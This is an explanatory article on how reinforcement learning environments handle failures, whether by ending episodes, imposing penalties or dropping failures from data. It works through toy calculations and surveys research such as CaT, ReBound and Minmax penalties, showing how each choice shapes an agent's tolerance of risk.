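# How ending training episodes at failures shapes what agents learn about risk

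## Three ways a training environment can treat a failure

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, called the agent, takes actions in an environment, and after each action the environment returns a number, the reward. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Engineers use the method to teach robots to walk, to build programs that play video games and, more recently, to train language models to carry out tasks on a computer.

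Agents often fail during training. A robot falls over, a simulated car hits the one in front, or a coding agent deletes the wrong files. The designer of the training environment has to decide what happens next. The environment can end the attempt immediately, apply a penalty and let the agent continue, or keep the failure out of the agent's experience entirely. Designers often leave this at the default setting, but it affects how much danger the trained agent will tolerate, by a factor of ten even in a very simple case. It also limits what the agent can learn about the danger.

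### States, rewards and values

The usual starting point is *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, it gets a reward and enters a new state. In one example, an office robot collects empty soda cans. Its state is its battery level, high or low, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go and recharge. Each can it collects earns a reward of 1. If it searches on a low battery, the battery may run out. Someone then has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

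An episode is one run of the agent from a start state to an end, such as one play of a game. The agent tries to maximize the total reward still to come, not just the next reward. If a task has no natural end, that total could be infinite, so researchers multiply each future reward by a discount factor, a number below 1, once for each step until it arrives. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts a bit over a third as much as the same reward now, and a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

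The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent expects from that state onward. An agent can't observe an endless future before learning a value, so most algorithms use bootstrapping, which means they update the estimate for one state from the estimate for the next. Suppose the agent estimates the value of its current state at 70. It takes an action, receives a reward of 1 and lands in a state whose value it estimates at 80. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for the first state is 1 + 0.99 × 80, or 80.2, and the algorithm moves the estimate of 70 part of the way towards it. Over many repetitions, the effect of a reward or a disaster spreads back to the estimates for the states that lead to it.

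### Why an ending is worth zero, and a time limit is not

By convention, the terminal state of an episode has value zero, so the target for the last step is just the last reward. Sutton and Barto justify this by treating the end as an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives zero reward forever. The convention is clearly right for a finished game of chess, but it is a modelling decision for a robot that has fallen over, since somebody could let it try to get up.

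Programmers also cap the length of episodes, for instance to stop an agent wandering in circles or to expose it to more varied starting points. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports that the cap is 1,000 steps in the standard simulated walking tasks. A two-legged runner called HalfCheetah stops only at the cap, while characters such as Hopper and Humanoid can also reach a natural terminal condition, typically a fall. A runner in full stride at step 1,000 hasn't failed, but some software still gives that last state a value of zero, even though the same stride has a high value mid-episode. Because the agent can't tell how much time has passed, it learns a misleading average of the two values.

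In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) recommend handling a time limit according to whether it is part of the task. If the limit is only a training convenience, the algorithm should keep using the estimated value of the last state, as though the episode had continued, and use zero only when the environment itself ends the episode. With this change, a simulated one-legged hopper trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. If the limit is part of the task, the algorithm should treat it as a true ending, and the agent should get the remaining time as part of its input. A hopper given this input and a 300-step limit learned to throw itself forward at the last moment, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". It gained distance this way, and the resulting fall would come only after the episode had ended.

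Researchers now use "truncation" for the first kind of stop, where an outside reason such as a time limit cuts the episode short and the last state keeps its value. For years, much of the field's code did not distinguish truncation from other endings. Gym, the predecessor to the Farama Foundation's widely used Gymnasium library of training environments, returned a single signal, "done", for every kind of ending. In July 2022, the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reported that only one of the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a popular learning algorithm, handled truncation correctly. The developers then split the signal into "terminated" and "truncated", partly so that old code would break and its owners would notice.

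The split still leaves designers to judge how to label some failures. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* lists a robot falling as a termination but a robot going out of bounds as a truncation. That makes sense if the boundary is just the edge of the laboratory. But if the designer regards leaving the permitted area as a failure, the truncation label causes a problem. The learner values the robot's last state as if the robot had walked on unharmed, so leaving carries no penalty unless the reward includes a separate one.

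### Ending, charging or hiding the failure

Under the terminal treatment, the episode ends at the failure and the agent can earn no later reward. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this by moving the agent to an absorbing state once it breaks its constraints. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of states, actions and rewards.) The designer may also add a terminal reward, usually a negative one.

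Under the penalized treatment, a failure reduces the agent's reward or uses up a budget, and the episode continues. The can-collecting robot, for example, loses 3, someone recharges it, and it goes back to work. A designer can often choose between ending the episode and penalizing the failure. Sutton and Barto describe two versions of a task in which a cart has to keep a pole balanced. In one, the episode ends when the pole falls, and the agent earns 1 for every step before that. In the other, the agent loses 1 for each fall, the pole is set upright again, and the episode continues. The best policy in both versions is to keep the pole up as long as possible, so the choice hardly matters when there is a single goal and nothing to trade against it.

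An environment can set a budget instead of a fixed fine. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximizes expected reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. A common way to solve such a problem is to subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and let the algorithm adjust the multiple until the agent meets the limit. In practice, this turns the budget back into a fine whose size the algorithm sets. Sun and colleagues distinguish tasks with a budget from what they call binary tasks, where a single violation, such as stepping into lava, makes the whole run unsafe.

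Under the unobserved treatment, the failure never reaches the learner. This can come about in quite different ways:

- *Prevented.* Somebody or something blocks the failure before it happens. Sun and colleagues describe an earlier scheme called HIRL, in which a person steps in when the agent picks an action that would lead to catastrophe. Software can do the same job.
- *Filtered.* The failure happens, but the designer removes the record of it before the learner updates. Leaving crashed runs out of a robot's training data is one example, and masking failed rollouts, the recorded attempts of a language-model agent, is another.
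- *Unnoticed.* The failure happens and the record stays in, but nothing in the reward marks it as a failure.

Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, ran a robot experiment that comes close to the unnoticed case. A chain of five motorized joints hung from a bar and had to learn to swing. An episode stopped whenever a motor drew more than 1 ampere, but the reward had no term for current. In one condition, the learner ignored the stop and valued the last state as if the swinging had continued. It kept overloading the motors because it had no way to connect the overload with any loss. Each method had only three training runs, but the result is what one would expect from the update rule.

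That experiment also shows that stopping the machine is separate from applying the terminal treatment, since Kobayashi's robot stopped but its learner went on counting future reward. A simulator can also keep running while the learner counts less reward. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that multiplies the credit for the current reward, and for everything after it, by a number between 0 and 1 whenever the agent violates a limit. In the version called virtual termination, the simulator keeps running after the credit is reduced. A multiplier of 0 has the same effect on the learner as a full ending, while 0.9 reduces the credit only slightly, so a training set-up can fall anywhere between carrying on and stopping. Its position depends on how much future reward the learner counts after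 a failure, whatever the simulator does.

### One world, three tolerated hazards

An agent's risk attitude here means how much hazard (the probability of failure at a given step) it accepts for a given gain, as shown by its choices. A toy problem is enough to show how much the environment's treatment of failure can change this attitude on its own.

The agent is in the same situation at every step and has the same two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1 per step. The risky action gives a reward of 1.5, and with probability *p* it causes a failure. The discount factor is 0.99, and the agent maximizes expected discounted reward. Always taking the safe action yields a total discounted reward of 100, as above.

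Say failure ends the episode. An agent that always plays risky gets 1.5 now, and with probability 1 − *p* it survives to face the same choice again. Its value *V* therefore satisfies

*V* = 1.5 + 0.99(1 − *p*)*V*, which gives *V* = 1.5 / (1 − 0.99(1 − *p*)).

With no hazard this is 150. With a hazard of 0.1% it is about 136, and with a hazard of 1% it is about 75. It falls below 100 at a hazard of roughly 0.5%, or one failure in 200 steps, and at higher hazards the agent plays safe. The hazard enters the formula in the same place as the discount factor because a discount factor is equivalent to a probability of "staying alive" from one step to the next, as Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*.

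If a failure subtracts 10 from the reward and the episode continues, the risky action earns an average of 1.5 − 10*p* per step. Always choosing it earns an average total of 150 − 1,000*p*, which stays above 100 until *p* reaches 5%.

Finally, say the designer drops failures from the data. Every risky step that remains shows a reward of 1.5 followed by more play. The learner puts always playing risky at 150 whatever *p* may be. (At a hazard of exactly 100% no risky step would survive the filter, and the learner would have nothing to go on.)

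| What happens at a failure | Estimated value of always playing risky | Hazard the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The episode ends | 1.5 / (1 − 0.99(1 − *p*)) | up to about 0.5% |
| The agent loses 10 and continues | 150 − 1,000*p* | up to 5% |
| The designer drops the failure from the data | 150 | any |

Suppose an agent plays safe and so values its situation at 100. In a single update, if it tries the risky action and survives, the target is 1.5 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.5, half a point better than safe. If it fails and the episode ends, the target is 1.5. If it fails and is fined, the target is 90.5. If the failure is left out of the data, there is no target. Compared with surviving, a failure therefore lowers the target by 99 points when the episode ends and by 10 when the agent is fined, and it has no effect when it is left out. Dividing the half-point gain by 99 gives the 0.5%, and dividing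 it by 10 gives the 5%.

Ending the episode works as an implicit fine of 99. An explicit fine of 99 with play continuing would give the same 0.5% threshold, so ending the episode is not inherently stricter. The size of the implicit fine also depends on settings unrelated to how bad the failure is. Lowering the discount factor to 0.9 reduces the value of the safe future to 10. A failure then loses the agent 9, and the agent accepts a hazard of up to 5.6%, slightly more than under the explicit fine of 10. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 lowers the threshold to 0.05%. Under the fine of 10, the threshold stays at 5% for all these discount factors.

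The general level of reward matters too. If 1 is added to every reward, the safe action gives 2 and the risky action gives 2.5. The penalized agent still accepts a failure risk of up to 5%, because the gap between the two actions has not changed. The agent whose episodes end now has twice as much to lose, so its limit falls to about 0.25%. Milosevic and colleagues prove a general version of this for their set-up. They show that a constant added to the reward contributes exactly that constant times the probability of survival, so it rewards the agent for staying alive. When rewards are negative, the effect can reverse and make ending the episode attractive, as Kobayashi found.

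Budgets give another pattern. Suppose the budget allows one expected failure in total, with the usual discounting. Always playing risky produces 100*p* discounted failures in expectation, so the agent can do so if the hazard is 1% or less. Above that, it has to play safe some of the time. At a hazard of 10%, for example, it would play risky on a tenth of its steps (again with discounting) and safe on the rest. Because the budget only limits total failure, the agent has no reason to stay below the limit.

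Pardo and colleagues trained agents on a similar problem. A car is stuck in a queue, nine slots from its exit, and earns a reward only if it gets there. Staying in the queue moves it forward with a probability of 50%. Overtaking moves it forward with a probability of 80%, but carries a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. With plenty of time, the car can reach the exit safely by staying in the queue. With exactly nine steps left, a car that only queues arrives about 0.2% of the time, and one that only overtakes arrives about 13% of the time. The agent that could observe the remaining time learned to adjust its driving to the time and distance left. Agents that could not observe it settled on fixed mixtures of safe and dangerous moves, which varied with the random seed. A collision ended the episode whenever it happened, but the reward the car stood to lose by it changed during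 the episode.

### Accepting a hazard and knowing its size

The agents in the toy problem face the same world with the same *p*, and each maximizes expected reward. None is risk-averse in the economist's sense of preferring a sure thing to a gamble with a higher average payoff. They differ only in how much reward they lose in training when they fail.

An agent's caution does not show that it knows how likely failure is. Calibration about catastrophe is how closely the failure probabilities predicted by an agent, or by its model of the world, match how often failure actually happens. If a calibrated agent predicts a 2% chance of failure on many occasions, failure follows on about 2% of them.

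An agent can be cautious without any such estimate. Under the terminal treatment with a hazard of 2%, the average target for one risky step is 100.5 − 99 × 0.02, or about 98.5. This is below 100, so the agent plays safe. Under the fine of 10, a hazard of 20% gives the same 98.5. An agent that stores only this number can choose well, but the designer can't tell from it whether failure is rare and severe or common and mild. To get the probability, the designer has to train a separate predictor. Tennenholtz and colleagues do this for an agent that a human supervisor may interrupt. They fit a model of the chance of interruption, using both the steps where the supervisor stepped in and the steps where the supervisor did nothing.

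Good calibration does not guarantee caution either. An agent could correctly estimate the hazard at 4% and still take the risky action every time, because that action has the higher expected reward when the penalty is only 10. Filtering out failures is worse for both calibration and caution. A data set without failures gives the learner no reason to avoid them, and a predictor fitted to the same data would estimate their probability as zero.

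These calculations assume that the learner has already found the correct averages for the data it gets, and that the world stays the same. Actual training is messier, and the toy problem leaves open several questions on which the treatments differ. Does ending episodes at failures reliably make an agent cautious, or can it make the agent reckless? Does an agent need to experience what follows a failure to act well near one? Can it learn how likely and how bad a catastrophe is if its experience ends when one occurs, or never includes one? Does the risk tolerance it learned in training persist in use, where a failure may have lasting consequences?

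## The case for ending the episode at failure

Researchers commonly end a training episode as soon as a simulated character falls over. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to copy example movements such as walking and flips, gives two reasons for doing so. First, a character earns nothing for the rest of the episode once its torso or head touches the ground, which discourages falling. Second, an untrained character soon falls and has trouble getting up, so if episodes continued after falls, most of the early data would show it struggling on the ground, and the network would use much of its capacity to model that. *DeepMimic* compares this to class imbalance, the difficulty a classifier has when nearly all its training examples are of one kind.

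The reasoning has changed little since then. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025) trains simulated rats, fruit flies and stick insects to follow reference movements, and ends an episode when the body strays too far from the reference, to avoid "training data in unrecoverable states". What counts as unrecoverable depends on the task. *SFV* (2018), which taught characters skills from video, also ended episodes at a fall, but switched the rule off for movements such as rolling, where the character has to touch the ground.

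Sun and colleagues give the general argument that an ideal policy never breaks its constraints, so the agent does not need to learn how to carry on after breaking one. They say that people likewise tend to stop when they meet a danger and rarely practise behaving safely in it.

Ending the episode also deters failure without requiring the designer to choose the size of a penalty. The agent loses all the reward it would have gone on to earn, so the deterrent grows with the amount at stake. In the toy problem above, the implicit penalty was 99. This works only if the agent's future rewards would have been positive overall. An agent with mostly negative rewards may get a higher return by failing early, as a later section describes.

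### Turning a constraint into an ending

Ordinary learning algorithms have no built-in way to handle the cost limit in a constrained MDP. Sun and colleagues therefore rewrite the problem as what they call an early-terminated MDP. They add the running total of cost to the state, and they add one absorbing state to the MDP. Nothing else changes while the total is within the limit. Once the total exceeds it, the agent moves to the absorbing state and receives a terminal reward, *r*ₑ. The new problem has no separate constraint, so any standard algorithm can be used on it.

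The two problems have the same best policy if *r*ₑ is low enough. A policy that stays within the limit never triggers the ending, so it earns the same reward in both. A policy that breaks the limit earns the reward it collects up to that point plus *r*ₑ, so a low enough *r*ₑ puts every such policy below the best one that stays within the limit.

Suppose the best safe route through a maze earns 25 in total, while a reckless route earns 40 before it runs into lava. If the ending carries no extra reward, the reckless route earns more. The safe route earns more only if the terminal reward is below −15. The guarantee therefore depends on a number the designer has to choose, which weakens the claim that the deterrent needs no tuning.

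The proof also assumes a deterministic world in which some policy never fails. If every policy carries some risk of failure, a very low terminal reward makes the agent put minimizing that risk ahead of everything else. Sun and colleagues found that lower values made their agents more conservative, with slightly lower costs and rewards. They settled on −10 for their mazes and −1 for the other tasks.

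They also calculate how much learning the method can save, measured by regret, the reward an agent misses out on while it is still learning. If *F* of the *S* states are forbidden, then in the worst case an agent that has to learn about all *S* states has at least *S* / (*S* − *F* + 1) times the regret of one whose episodes end at the forbidden states. With 1,000 states and 400 forbidden, the factor is about 1.7. But the derivation assumes that an agent can never leave the forbidden region once it has entered, which makes time spent after a failure wasted by definition. The result therefore doesn't apply to tasks where the agent could recover.

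Early termination also limits exploration in practice, because an agent that goes back to the start after every mistake sees only a small part of its world. To address this, Sun and colleagues added a recurrent network, which summarizes the last few steps and helps the agent generalize to places it has rarely visited. They tested the combination on a maze 16 units wide, where the agent started in the centre and had 32 steps to reach a goal on the right-hand edge without touching lava.

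| Method | Successes, easy maze | Successes, hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Early termination with a recurrent network | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization, which builds the limit into each update | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| A standard algorithm with a self-adjusting fine | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| TD3, the algorithm underneath the early-termination method | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The gap is large, but the methods differ in more than how they treat failure. In a separate comparison with a fixed starting point, adding the recurrent network to TD3 made a big difference by itself, so the network probably contributed to the maze results.

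The walking experiments are cleaner evidence for the argument about wasted data. Sun and colleagues trained a hopper, a walker and a humanoid to move forward without the usual bonus for staying upright. The agents learned to move only when episodes ended at a fall. The best policy in these tasks would avoid falling anyway, so ending the episode helps the agent find that policy without changing which policy is best.

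Some of their other tasks allowed some cost per episode, such as 50 units for a simulated car that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. They still ended the episode at the first unit. In the car task, this zero-tolerance version achieved higher reward and lower cost than one that kept track of the remaining budget. They also describe a case where the zero-tolerance version would fail, in which a ring of costly ground surrounds the agent and the budget allows one crossing. If the episode ends as soon as the agent steps on the ring, it never learns what to do on the other side.

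### An observer who loses patience

In an early-terminated MDP, the designer defines what counts as a failure. Tennenholtz and colleagues consider a case where nobody has defined it. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car may put up with a few rough moments and then ask the car to stop, without explaining which manoeuvres bothered them.

In their model, each action adds a hidden cost to a running total, and at every step the episode ends with probability

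1 / (1 + exp(−(*total cost so far* − *b*))).

The number *b* represents the observer's tolerance. With *b* = 5, a passenger with no complaints has a 0.7% chance of ending the ride at each step. The chance rises to 12% at a total cost of 3, 50% at 5 and 88% at 7. An extra jolt with a cost of 1 therefore raises the chance only from 0.7% to 1.8% on a smooth ride, but from 27% to 50% on a ride that has already reached a total of 4. Costs can also be negative, so good driving can make up for earlier mistakes.

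The agent sees only whether the ride continues, and the interruption model described earlier uses this to estimate the hidden costs. The agent receives the estimated running total of these costs as part of its input and uses the estimated probability of survival as its discount factor. The costs are hardest to estimate when the probability that the passenger will stop the car is very high or very low. For example, when a passenger is almost certain to stop the car, one more jolt hardly changes the probability, so the data provide little information about that jolt's cost.

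To test this on human judgements, Tennenholtz and colleagues asked five people to watch recorded drives from a video game in which the agent earns reward by overtaking. They were to end a drive when they felt "continual discomfort", a deliberately vague instruction, and they produced 512 terminations. A model trained on these examples then simulated the passenger while new agents learned to drive.

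A standard learner with no model of the passenger scored 4.9, averaged over five training runs. Subtracting a constant from the reward at each termination raised this to 7.4. The agent that modelled the hidden costs scored 8.3, and also subtracting its estimated costs from the reward at every step raised its score to 11.8. These scores exclude the penalties. But that last addition doesn't reliably help. In a version where a programmed passenger disliked the car collecting coins, it lowered the score from 8.7 to 6.0.

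All of these agents, including the lowest-scoring one, lost all their future reward when the passenger stopped the ride. That loss deters an agent only if it can trace the loss back to its causes, which in this game could be up to 30 decisions earlier.

### When every episode ends at once

In *CaT* ("Constraints as Terminations"), Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) make the main objection to ending the episode at every violation. The signal is sparse, because the episode ends whether a motor is slightly over its limit or about to burn out. The agent also never experiences recovering from a violation, because the episode has already ended.

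The problem is worst early in training. Chane-Sane and colleagues wanted to teach Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, to walk while satisfying more than 60 constraint terms, including limits on motor torque, joint speed, foot impact and posture. An untrained robot always breaks at least one of them. If any violation ends the episode, every episode ends almost immediately, and the learner cannot distinguish better actions from worse ones. When they tried this in simulation, the robot earned a reward of 0.

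Their test was not a full replication, because it used Sun and colleagues' termination rule without the recurrent network. Still, the two sets of results are consistent. The maze agent could take several safe steps before it reached any lava, so it could compare long episodes with short ones, but the robot had no safe stretch to start from.

### Making the loss depend on the violation

Chane-Sane and colleagues keep the idea that a violation should cost the agent its future, but make the loss proportional to the size of the violation. At each step, they calculate a termination probability, δ, like this:

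1. For each constraint, measure how far the robot is over the limit. If it is within the limit, the violation is 0.
2. Divide by a running average of the worst violation of that constraint in recent batches of data, and cap the result at 1.
3. Multiply by a ceiling, which is the highest termination probability that this constraint can cause.
4. Take the largest result across all the constraints. That is δ.

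Solo-12 has a torque limit of 3 newton-metres. Suppose a motor reaches 3.6, a violation of 0.6. If the worst recent violation is 1.2 and the ceiling is 0.2, this constraint gives (0.6 / 1.2) × 0.2 = 0.1. δ is then 0.1 unless another constraint gives a higher number.

The algorithm multiplies the reward for this step, and the credit for everything after it, by 1 − δ and continues the simulation rather than stopping it at random. If the robot's expected future reward was 100, it is now 90, so this violation acts as a penalty of 10. At 4.2 newton-metres, the penalty would be 20.

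This gives the robot a reason to recover. If it gets back under the limit after one step, it keeps 90% of its later credit. If it stays at 3.6 for five steps, it keeps 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A hard stop would remove all of its later credit in either case.

The method gets stricter as the robot improves. Once the worst recent violation has fallen to 0.6, the same overshoot of 0.6 gives the full 0.2. Chane-Sane and colleagues also raised the ceiling for most constraints from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. They kept it at 1 for knee or body collisions and excessive force on the feet, which they considered most serious.

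On flat ground in simulation, the robot earned an average reward of 683 and exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time. With a competing method that penalizes violations, it averaged 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. When Chane-Sane and colleagues set every ceiling to 1, the robot again learned nothing. Making the loss proportional wasn't enough by itself, because the ceilings also had to be low enough for the robot to explore.

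They then ran the trained policies on the real robot over an obstacle course, with 40 attempts at each obstacle. The robot had to climb stairs forwards and sideways, walk up a slope and get onto a platform about as high as its own body. It succeeded in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. It did worst on the sideways stairs, which it often would not climb and managed only 43% of the time.

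A second version made following the commanded speed another constraint instead of a reward. It climbed the sideways stairs in 85% of attempts and succeeded in 91% overall, but exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time. Chane-Sane and colleagues suspect that it explored unsafe movements more readily to meet the speed constraint. That would make sense, since the robot now also lost future reward for standing still in front of the stairs. An agent trained this way avoids whatever the designer has listed as a violation, which here included hesitation, so ending episodes doesn't produce caution in general.

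Later users have found that the multiplication can weaken ordinary penalties. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to work under lunar gravity. If such a robot receives a penalty of 2 for using too much power and δ is 0.5, the penalty shrinks to 1 just when the robot violates a limit. The researchers avoid this by writing such terms as rewards that never go below zero. Their robot violated its softer limits for as little as a tenth of the time that an unconstrained one did, and it never violated the hard ones.

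### What the agent is maximizing

Scaling down future rewards with a multiplier discourages violations, but it isn't obvious what problem the agent ends up solving. Milosevic and colleagues answer this for their credit multiplier, introduced earlier. CaT has the same form, with 1 − δ as the multiplier.

They interpret the discount factor as a random clock. At a discount factor of 0.99, the clock has a 1% chance of stopping at each step. The agent survives each step with a probability equal to that step's multiplier. It maximizes the expected reward at the moment the clock stops, and that reward counts only if the agent has survived until then. The matching safety constraint is a minimum probability of surviving until the clock stops.

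A constraint on survival is different from a limit on total damage. In their experiments, Milosevic and colleagues set the multiplier to exp(−λ × *violation*), where λ controls how strict the method is. With λ = 0.2, an agent that always accumulates a total violation of 2.5 by the time limit has a survival probability of exp(−0.5), or 61%. A second agent has no violations 61% of the time and a total violation of 100 the other 39% of the time, when its survival probability is practically zero. Both agents have a 61% chance of survival overall, but the average damage is 2.5 for the first and 39 for the second.

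Milosevic and colleagues prove that total cost can grow without limit while the survival probability stays the same. An agent that has already lost nearly all its future credit can lose very little more through further damage. This applies even more strongly to a hard stop, after which the learner can't tell a minor accident from a disaster. A cost budget would distinguish between them if someone measured the costs.

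In experiments with a simulated human body with 90 muscles, Milosevic and colleagues set limits on walking speed, ground impact, joint torque and muscle use. Exceeding a limit means the current step is going badly, and there is no allowance of violations to use up. Their method reached its most human-like walk after 21 million training steps, compared with 90 million for a specialized method. The two walks matched human data about equally well (63% and 65%).

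Results were mixed on a set of navigation tasks with explicit cost budgets. In one task, a simulated car has to press buttons while avoiding hazards. With λ fixed, one of the researchers' two algorithms either went over the budget or lost most of its reward. They say the method offers no hard guarantee and still needs tuning. For the walking experiments, they had to calibrate the limits for each body before training.

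### A speed limit that stopped mattering

A spacecraft that grabs debris is a good candidate for limits that apply at every step. A budget for contact force would let it hit the debris too hard and make up for it afterwards, when the debris might already have broken. Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used CaT to train a simulated two-armed spacecraft to fly up to a tumbling object, press a disc against each of two opposite faces, and bring the object to rest.

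CaT divides each violation by the worst recent one, which causes a problem when a strict limit is meant for only one phase of a task. The spacecraft should drift at no more than 0.01 metres per second during the capture, but it has to fly at about 0.1 during the approach. If the strict limit applies throughout, every approach produces a violation of about 0.09. A drift that is 0.01 over the limit during the capture is then only 11% of the worst violation. With a ceiling of 0.25 on the termination probability, that drift has only about a 0.03 chance of ending the episode. The spacecraft therefore loses hardly anything by breaking the limit during the capture, when precision matters most.

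They solved this by splitting the limit in two. A loose limit of 0.08 metres per second always applies, and a tight limit of 0.01 applies only while the arms are touching the object. Because the tight limit has its own scale, the same drift counts as close to the worst case. They also raised the tight limit's maximum termination probability to 0.5, so the probability of termination for that drift rises from 0.03 to about 0.5. The separate scale accounts for a factor of nine in that increase, and the higher maximum for a factor of two.

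In 1,000 simulated trials, the spacecraft succeeded 99.5% of the time. Its body never hit the object, and it exceeded the contact-force limit in 0.27% of time steps. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also trained a version with a single speed limit that tightened on contact but kept one scale for the whole task. That version succeeded in only 23.8% of trials. It grasped the object every time and rarely let go, but its body kept drifting about five times as fast as in the full version. The method was tested only in simulation and offers no worst-case guarantee.

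The same dilution can occur in any task where some stages produce larger constraint violations than others. In the toy problem, the effective penalty for a failure depended on the discount factor and the general level of reward. Under CaT, it also depends on the largest violations the agent commits elsewhere in the task, so an agent that commits large violations in one stage can learn to be careless in another.

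## The case for penalizing failure and letting the episode continue

An agent can continue its task after many failures. A delivery robot that clips a kerb can back up and drive on, and a warehouse robot that drops a box can pick it up again. If the designer lets the episode continue, they can penalize a crash more than a scratch, and the agent gets to practise recovering, which it will need to do if its real job continues after a mistake.

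*ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) describes a one-tenth-scale racing car meant to teach itself to drive fast around an indoor track. When the car hits a wall, a separate hand-designed controller backs it away, and the car is driving again within seconds. Most earlier methods for this kind of training still treat the crash as the end of the episode, so the learner counts a loss that the car never suffers. Honda and colleagues call this a "hidden collision penalty". It adds to the penalty they chose deliberately, which is proportional to the car's speed just before impact.

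### What a recoverable crash costs

In the toy problem, an agent whose episode ends loses 99, its whole discounted future reward. If a failure instead leaves the agent without reward for *k* steps before the episode continues, the loss is 99 × (1 − 0.99^*k*). In one of Honda and colleagues' simulations, recovery took 38 steps on average, which gives a loss of about 31. With that loss, the agent accepts a hazard of up to 1.6%, three times as much as when failure ends the episode. Ending the episode overstates the loss from a failure by more when recovery is faster.

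Honda and colleagues compared three ways of valuing a crash in training. The first treats the crash as the end of the episode. The second treats recovery as instantaneous, so the car receives only the explicit penalty. The third, ReBound, discounts future rewards according to how long recovery took. They tested each trained car on three simulated tracks until its first crash or for 500 steps, whichever came first.

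| Treatment of a crash in training | Average return on the three tracks | Test runs with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Ending | 53, 136, 162 | 70%, 87%, 73% |
| Instant recovery | 11, 85, 53 | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| ReBound | 140, 235, 221 | 3%, 30%, 33% |

Surprisingly, removing a penalty made the car crash less. Honda and colleagues argue that ending the episode creates a sharp drop in the value function right beside the wall, which the network smooths out. Its estimates are then wrong near the walls, where a racing car needs them to be accurate because the fastest line passes close by. When the car can recover, the value drops by only about a third, and the network learns this smaller drop more accurately.

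But continuing after the crash was not enough by itself. ReBound also subtracts a running average from every reward to keep learning stable, and without this step it scored lower than the ending treatment on all three tracks. With a different learning algorithm, ReBound helped on two tracks and hurt on the third. On the real car, with one training run per method, ReBound averaged 2.0 metres per second, compared with 1.2 for the ending treatment.

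### How large the penalty has to be

A designer who lets the episode continue has to choose the penalty. In the toy problem, the agent accepts a hazard of up to 0.5 divided by the penalty, so limiting the hazard to 0.1% requires a penalty of 500. Real tasks rarely have such a simple formula, but researchers have worked out what the penalty depends on.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that failure can become unavoidable before it happens. A robot that has rolled off a shelf, for example, can no longer avoid hitting the floor. The viability kernel is the set of states from which an agent can avoid failure forever. A penalty for failure is large enough if it makes leaving this set always worse than staying in it.

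They prove that a finite penalty can do this if the world is deterministic and there is a limit, *T*, on how many steps a doomed agent can put off the failure. Larger penalties work too, since an agent that never fails never pays them. Leaving out a small term for the step on which the agent leaves the safe set, a sufficient penalty is

(*most reward a doomed agent can collect* − *value of the worst safe state*) / γ^*T*,

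where γ is the discount factor. The division is there because the agent discounts a penalty that arrives late. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a delay of 100 steps, the penalty has to be 2.7 times as large as one that arrives immediately. With a discount factor of 0.6, a delay of nine steps makes it about 100 times as large.

Massiani and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.6 for a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When they gave a reward of 1 only for reaching the target state, any penalty above zero was enough. When they gave the reward for being near the target distance at any speed, the satellite could earn it while already doomed to fail, and the penalty had to be 111. When they instead subtracted reward for high speeds and thruster use, some safe states became less attractive than doomed ones, and the penalty had to be at least 136. They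 advise penalizing the earliest event that makes failure unavoidable.

The proof assumes that failure ends the episode. The result also holds if the episode continues, but the penalty has to be larger because the agent can still collect reward after failing. Many algorithms also reward an agent for keeping its choices varied, so it never quite rules out a dangerous action. For these algorithms, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty gives exactly the constrained solution, though a large enough one comes as close as the designer likes. Ending the episode at failure adds to the penalty here too, because the agent can't collect the bonus for variety afterwards.

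### The Minmax penalty

In a random world, even the best agent may sometimes fail. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, therefore look for a penalty that makes the agent fail as rarely as possible. They call it the Minmax penalty, and it depends on two properties of the environment:

- The diameter, *D*, is the longest time an episode can take on average, over all starting states and all policies that eventually reach an end.
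- The controllability, *C*, measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of a safe ending. It is 1 in a deterministic task and 0 if the agent's actions make no difference.

The penalty is normally (*highest reward* − *lowest reward*) × *D* / *C*. Over an episode, a risky policy can earn at most (*highest reward* − *lowest reward*) × *D* more than a safer one. But it fails more often, by at least *C*, so its expected extra penalty is at least *C* times the penalty. If that extra penalty exceeds the most the risky policy could gain, the risky policy can't be the best one. If rewards range from −0.1 to 1, *D* is 50 and *C* is 0.5, the penalty is 1.1 × 50 / 0.5 = 110.

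Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that no penalty smaller than the formula's is enough. That can't be true of every task, since an agent with a high-reward goal nearby will avoid lava with little or no penalty. The formula is better understood as a worst-case bound.

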